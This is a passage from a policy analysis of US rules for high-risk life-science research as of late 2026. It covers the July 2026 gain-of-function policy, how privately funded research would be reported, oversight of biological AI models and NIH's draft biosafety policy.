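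The funder clearly matters only for the exception covering entities of concern. Federal agencies may not fund life-science research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or individual. The ban includes purely computational work. An American university could not use a federal grant to build a protein model with a laboratory in such a country, but the ban would not stop a company from paying for the same collaboration itself. About 29% of the models with organisation data in Epoch's database involved organisations from more than one country, but there is no count of how many would fall under the exception.

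President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set reporting requirements that applied regardless of who funded the model. As Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains, developers had to report to the government if they used more than 10²³ operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences. They had to describe their cybersecurity, their tests for dangerous abilities and other precautions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

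| Rule | Purely computational research | Does the funder matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Developers report biological sequence models above 10²³ operations | No |
| 2024 policy (replaced) | Voluntary oversight of the most worrying models | No |
| July 2026 policy | Not prohibited, except with entities of concern | Only for the exception |

The uncovered share under the 2023 threshold would have depended heavily on whether models were weighted equally or by compute. With the compute figures assumed above, the threshold would have covered two of the four biology-specific models in the sample, but 99% of the four models' combined compute. It would have missed nearly every model in Epoch's full database, because so few are that large.

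Under the July 2026 ban, close to 100% of these models are uncovered, however they are weighted. If 60 of 100 models had federal grants, the ban would cover only those of the 60 that involved entities of concern, so more than the other 40 would be uncovered. A funding breakdown would still show who pays for the field, but it would be almost no help in identifying which models a federal rule constrains.

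The White House science office must convene an interagency group to monitor AI and biology, including in silico research, but the policy does not require developers to send the group anything.

### Access and safeguards

For an AI model, who can use it may matter more than who paid for it, because anyone can copy an open model and run it elsewhere, whereas a dangerous virus stays in a freezer unless someone moves it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* places 13 of its 57 leading tools in the "Red" category of highest concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that 61.5% of such tools are fully open source, which is 8 of the 13.

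Steph Guerra of RAND, interviewed in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities and research institutes, than about companies' proprietary ones, which already have restricted access. If she is right, the models with the most federal funding could be the more worrying ones. NTI accepts that closed models may protect against some misuse but notes that outsiders then know less about what the models can do. Both points are reasonable, and they concern different risks. Guerra's is that a stranger could misuse a public tool, while NTI's is that a company could have a capability that nobody outside has examined.

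Epoch found documented voluntary safeguards for 95% of frontier LLMs, which are mostly private, and for 1.4% of the other models. Most developers of biology-specific models with safeguards altered the model after training or removed dangerous sequences from the training data. Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 were trained without certain viral data. Epoch didn't test whether these measures work, and it warns that users can undo some of them by training an open model further on the missing data.

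Who funds the work matters again when someone builds what a model has designed. Researchers have already used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then built working viruses from them, as Zakaria describes. Those viruses were harmless to people, but the July 2026 policy would cover building a human pathogen the same way with federal money.

Automated laboratories allow one organisation to design experiments and another to carry them out. In one collaboration, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments using robots at Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make proteins more cheaply, which raises no obvious concern. If a similar project involved a pathogen, the duty to evaluate it would depend on whether the company running the laboratory took federal life-science money, even if another company had designed every experiment.

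## The first official count of nonfederal high-risk research

No federal agency has published a count of the high-risk biological research done without federal money. The July 2026 policy should produce one, because institutions that take federal life-science money must now report such research every year. The count will be hard to interpret because it leaves out every institution with no federal life-science funding, and the others classify their own work. It may also never become public. By early December 2026 there was no sign that any agency had begun collecting reports.

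### What the 2025 order asked for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025. Section 5 gave the White House science office 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal funding, along with other life-science research that could seriously harm society. If the government lacked the legal powers for this, the office had to send the President a legislative proposal by the same date. The Congressional Research Service wrote that previous policies had not covered nonfederally funded research, though the 2014 policy did cover some of it at federally funded institutions.

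The White House does not appear to have published either the strategy or the proposal. The order did not require publication, so internal versions may exist. But the July 2026 policy came out more than eight months after the deadline, and its footnote on private funding still describes the work as yet to be done. An interagency working group "will" explore regulation, legislation and other actions, but the footnote names no members and sets no date for the group to finish.

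Section 5 also called for DNA synthesis screening in places without federal funding. The November 2026 screening policy does not achieve this because it binds only buyers with federal life-science funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT made the same point in comments relayed by a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), and said he hoped suppliers would respond by screening all their customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to close the gap and says the legislative text already exists.

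The new count comes from sections 4 and 6 of the order. Section 4 required a replacement for the 2024 policy within 120 days, by 2 September 2025. Bryce Nickels, who reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until that August, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the White House to miss this deadline. The policy arrived more than ten months late. Section 6 required the policy to include a way for federally funded institutions to report DGOF research, including nonfederal projects as far as the law allows. The reporting duty therefore covers only federally funded institutions, whereas section 5 had called for tracking across the whole country.

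### How the reports reach the White House

The U.S. government's July 2026 policy sets out a chain with three steps:

1. An institution that takes federal life-science money evaluates all its life-science research against the definitions of DGOF and potential DGOF research.
2. Once a year, it reports any nonfederal research that meets either definition to the agency that gives it the most life-science money (its "primary" funding agency, in the policy's terms).
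3. The agency includes this information in its own annual report to the White House science office, the national security adviser and the White House budget office.

The policy does not define the unit of "research" to be reported. One university might report a laboratory's whole influenza programme as a single entry, while another might list six experiments separately. Gryphon Scientific's "research activities" have the same problem, but the agencies could still fix it for this count by issuing a standard form.

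Adding up the reports could also count some work twice. If two universities share a foundation grant and one answers to NIH and the other to the Department of Agriculture, both agencies may report the project to the White House, which could spot the duplicate only if the reports identify individual projects. A five-year project would also appear in five annual reports, so adding several years together would greatly overstate the number of projects.

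Agencies have one way to check part of what institutions report. Key personnel on federal proposals must disclose their nonfederal research support, including in-kind support such as materials. An agency could compare these disclosures with the institution's report and ask about omissions, such as a foundation grant for virus work. But scientists who never apply for federal money don't make these disclosures.

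### Who would report

In Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya says one of the policy's principles is that "the entirety of the biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks". The binding duties cover much less. Universities will probably file most of the reports. They do about $30 billion a year of nonfederal life-science research, nearly all of it at institutions with federal life-science grants. Companies with such grants must also report.

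An institution with no federal funding doesn't have to report, and would have trouble doing so voluntarily. The policy encourages it to adopt equivalent oversight, but reports go to an institution's primary federal life-science funding agency, which it lacks. Even a start-up that evaluates every experiment would be missing from the count unless an agency offered to accept its report.

Institutions that do report may also miss some of their own projects. The policy defines a principal investigator as someone seeking or receiving federal research money. A virologist who works entirely on foundation grants is not a principal investigator, and so does not have the personal duties to evaluate and attest that apply to a colleague with an NIH grant. The university must find the virologist's project through its own procedures. A university that puts every project through one internal form should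 find it easily, but one that built its checks around federal grant applications could miss it.

The text is inconsistent about which institutions need a review panel. In one passage, the requirement applies to institutions that propose or support federally funded research with DGOF potential. In another, it applies to any institution with federal life-science funding. The panel needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the research under review. A 15-person company with one federal grant may not employ five such people, so the wider version would probably require it to recruit outsiders. Under the narrower version, the same company might have no panel, and its report would rest on the judgement of the scientists doing the work.

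### What institutions would have to recognise

The count depends on how thousands of reviewers read the definitions of DGOF and potential DGOF research. An experiment that neither seeks nor achieves any of the seven listed results counts as DGOF research only if it has a "substantial risk" of achieving one. The threshold for potential DGOF research is lower. Experts must expect the result with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy doesn't give a number for either threshold.

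A biological agent can be a microbe that harms people, animals, plants or any other living thing, or one that spoils food or damages equipment. Both definitions require harm to society, which can be economic, such as lost trade in a farm commodity, and can include an "information hazard", meaning damage from knowledge that the research makes available. According to a footnote, reviewers should also weigh any benefit for developing medical products, so two careful reviewers could agree on all the facts about a vaccine experiment and still classify it differently.

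Many scientists dispute the U.S. government's description of the policy, in its official summary, as "a single, clear standard". According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The count could therefore be far too low or far too high, and nobody will know which without checking a sample of projects.

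Experience since the order suggests that classification will be difficult. In 2025 NIH required all awardees to review their ongoing research, as the University of Maine told its scientists. Funders suspended 40 projects that year, and 虎嗅网 reports that about half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended work concerned antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. These decisions used the order's definition, which is narrower than the policy's in some respects. For example, the order covers making human populations more susceptible to an agent, while the policy also covers animals and plants.

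Combining a future nonfederal count with the federal count of 40 projects would not give a meaningful nonfederal share, because the federal count came from one set of reviewers applying an older definition. If 40 were a fair count of federal projects, about 13 nonfederal projects would make up a quarter of the total.

Research this rare is hard to count accurately because even a small error rate could produce more false reports than real ones. Suppose institutions evaluate 2,000 nonfederal projects, of which four actually are potential DGOF research. If reviewers catch all four but wrongly flag 1% of the others, they will report about 24 projects, about 20 of them by mistake. Biosafety officers have reported enhanced pathogen work far more often than federal reviewers have seen it, so this kind of over-reporting is a realistic possibility.

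### Reasons to report and reasons not to

An institution that fails to report risks the policy's funding penalties. The policy also makes compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Whistleblowers can sue under the act and keep part of the money recovered, so a laboratory technician could have a financial reason to expose a false report. These risks should push cautious universities to report anything doubtful.

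Reporting also has drawbacks for universities. The policy aims to end all DGOF research, whoever pays for it, so a university that reports a privately funded DGOF project tells the government, its main funder, that it hosts work the government wants to end. The university can avoid this by stopping the project, changing the experiments or deciding that the definition doesn't apply. The reports may therefore include almost no confirmed DGOF projects but more potential ones.

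The order could make the problem worse. It told agencies to have funding recipients certify that they do not "operate, participate in, or fund" certain dangerous research, but it is unclear whether this covers only research in foreign countries. If agencies decide that it also covers domestic research, reporting a domestic DGOF project would amount to admitting a breach of the award terms. The July 2026 policy's list of award terms omits this certification, so agencies will need to settle the matter before institutions can report freely.

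A firm with a single $300,000 federal life-science grant and a large private research programme could also leave the system by declining to renew the grant. It would stop reporting, and the count would fall even though the research had not changed. Under the policy, institutions without equivalent oversight may lose eligibility for future funding, but this matters only to firms that expect to apply again.

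The policy's checks on false answers focus on federally funded work. Each year, the new independent review body may audit up to 25% of negative attestations, which are statements, submitted with proposals for federal money, that a project does not involve DGOF research. The policy has no matching audit for the nonfederal reports.

Fear of the rules could lead scientists to do less research as well as report less of it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters that the policy was intended to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology objected, in a statement quoted by CIDRAP, that the policy broadly defines several categories of research whose loss would weaken the response to outbreaks. If they are right, some scientists will drop projects that come near the definitions, including safe ones. A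 low first count could then mean that institutions had little such work, that they hid it or that they had abandoned it.

### What the count would show for 100 projects

The invented country with 100 pathogen projects shows how far the official number might be from the true one. Of the 100 projects, 60 have federal funding, 25 have nonfederal funding at institutions that take federal life-science money, and 15 are at institutions with no federal money. If a fifth of each group is potential DGOF research, the groups contain 12, 5 and 3 such projects. The first row of the table shows the result if every institution follows the policy perfectly. Each other row changes one assumption.

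| Case | Federal projects | Nonfederal projects reported | True nonfederal projects | Nonfederal share in the count | True nonfederal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reporting | 12 | 5 | 8 | 29% | 40% |
| Funded institutions miss two projects | 12 | 3 | 8 | 20% | 40% |
| Funded institutions wrongly add five projects | 12 | 10 | 8 | 45% | 40% |
| No potential DGOF research at unfunded institutions | 12 | 5 | 5 | 29% | 29% |
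| All 15 projects at unfunded institutions are potential DGOF research | 12 | 5 | 20 | 29% | 63% |

With perfect reporting, the count includes five of the eight nonfederal projects. The last two rows are more troubling because the White House would receive the same reports in both, although the true nonfederal share is 29% in one and 63% in the other. Better compliance would not help, because the missing projects are at institutions that are not required to report.

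The official count of five projects could help estimate the share of research that a project-level rule does not cover, but not the share that an institution-wide rule misses. The five projects fall outside the funding ban, but their institutions must evaluate them, so an institution-wide rule already covers them. The research it does not cover is at institutions without federal funding, and none of it can appear in the count.

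Comparing this count with federal projects also requires care, because agencies will know how many proposals went to the review body, while institutions will report research already under way. The federal count should exclude rejected proposals and include projects funded in earlier years that are still active. For a fair percentage, both counts should cover projects active in the same year and classified by the same standard.

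### Whether the public would see the totals

Section 6 of the order called for a publicly available source of information about the research that institutions report, subject to national security and intellectual property concerns. The policy does not provide one for nonfederal research. Its only annual public report comes from the independent review body and covers that body's recommendations on federal funding. The nonfederal figures go to three White House offices, and the policy does not require any of them to publish the figures.

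Agencies will treat the nonfederal reports as proprietary business information "as appropriate". This could reassure companies and lead them to submit more complete reports. It could also keep outsiders from checking whether an entry belongs in the count, because freedom of information law exempts confidential commercial information from release.

A national total would be unlikely to expose trade secrets. But if the Department of Agriculture reported a single nonfederal project on a poultry virus, specialists might guess whose it was. The White House could avoid this by combining the agencies' figures. A useful total would separate universities from companies, DGOF from potential DGOF, and new projects from continuing ones. It would also give the number of institutions that reported no projects and the number that did not reply.

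### Where implementation stood at the end of 2026

The policy sets three groups of deadlines, counted from 20 July 2026.

| Time allowed | Date | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 18 October 2026 | A single independent review body |
| 120 days | 17 November 2026 | Agency guidance for institutions, and lists of foreign entities of concern |
| 180 days | 16 January 2027 | Institutions' review panels, contact officers, training and procedures, and the new award terms |

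The policy also gives two different deadlines for agency guidance, 180 days in its opening section and 120 days in the section on implementation. The earlier deadline may be for instructions to institutions and the later one for changes to the agencies' own funding procedures, but the text doesn't make this distinction clearly. NIH has adopted the 120-day deadline. Institutions' own systems are due on day 180, so they would have 60 days to prepare if guidance came on day 120 and none if it came on day 180.

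Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes still showed NIH's guidance as pending, but the latest dated entry in that update is from 16 November, one day before the deadline, so it does not prove that NIH missed the deadline. NIH issued guidance on the DNA screening policy faster, eight days after the policy was published. Potential DGOF projects remain suspended until both the guidance and the review body are in place.

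No date has been set for the first annual reports. If agencies wait for institutions to have procedures in place and then ask for a full year of data, the first reports would arrive in early 2028, and the White House would see them later that year. Agencies could get a figure much sooner by asking institutions for a list of current projects in early 2027. The list would also provide a baseline, useful because some of the suspended federal projects may continue with private money. Without start dates and funding histories, agencies could not distinguish these projects in the first count from research that was never federally funded.

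### NIH's draft biosafety policy

NIH's August 2026 draft would change a different set of records, those of institutional biosafety committees. If a company has an NIH grant for a software tool and uses its own money to study an ordinary strain of influenza, the current Guidelines don't cover the influenza work. The draft would, because it includes unmodified microbes and any NIH funding would trigger it.

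The draft covers research that an institution sponsors as well as research on its premises. NIH would require funded institutions to ensure that both comply, whoever provides the money. If a drug company with an NIH award hired a contract laboratory with none, the rules could therefore apply to the project there. The extent of this coverage would depend on how NIH interprets "sponsored", but it could include some private experiments that a rule based only on who performs the research would miss.

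In other ways the draft is narrower than the July 2026 policy. The draft applies to laboratory biomedical research that poses a known or potential risk to human health. Genetically modified plants, and plant pathogens that do not cause human disease, would be outside it, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026). A company that works only on a crop fungus and takes federal life-science money could therefore have duties under the July policy but none under the draft.

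Institutions now register their committees with NIH and update the details every year. Under the draft, they would instead give NIH a written assurance that they will comply. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years. Institutions would post the current list of committee members on their own websites. NIH would still know which institutions had given assurances, but the four-year cycle could delay updates to its records when an institution enters or leaves the system.

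Companies that register voluntarily could disappear from the records. In the draft, NIH asks for ideas on encouraging voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund, so it has not settled how to deal with them. If it accepts assurances only from institutions it funds, outsiders will lose one of the few public records of companies that follow the rules by choice. But committees would have to approve fewer types of clinical trial, which should remove some of the private clinics that now make the register a poor guide to laboratory research.

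The draft's publication requirements could be more useful. NIH already requires institutions to post the approved minutes of biosafety committee meetings held since June 2025. The draft would impose a standard template for minutes and require institutions to post all their incident reports, including minor ones that NIH would no longer receive. A researcher could then compare minutes from hundreds of institutions and count the projects involving particular pathogens, without waiting for a White House release. Individual members could approve some lower-risk work on a committee's behalf, so the minutes might be less complete for that work than for work on the most dangerous agents.

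Such a count would cover nonfederal projects at NIH-funded institutions, though someone would still have to find out who paid for each one. Like the White House count, it would miss private laboratories with no NIH funding unless they chose to take part. The new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so no earlier than June 2027.
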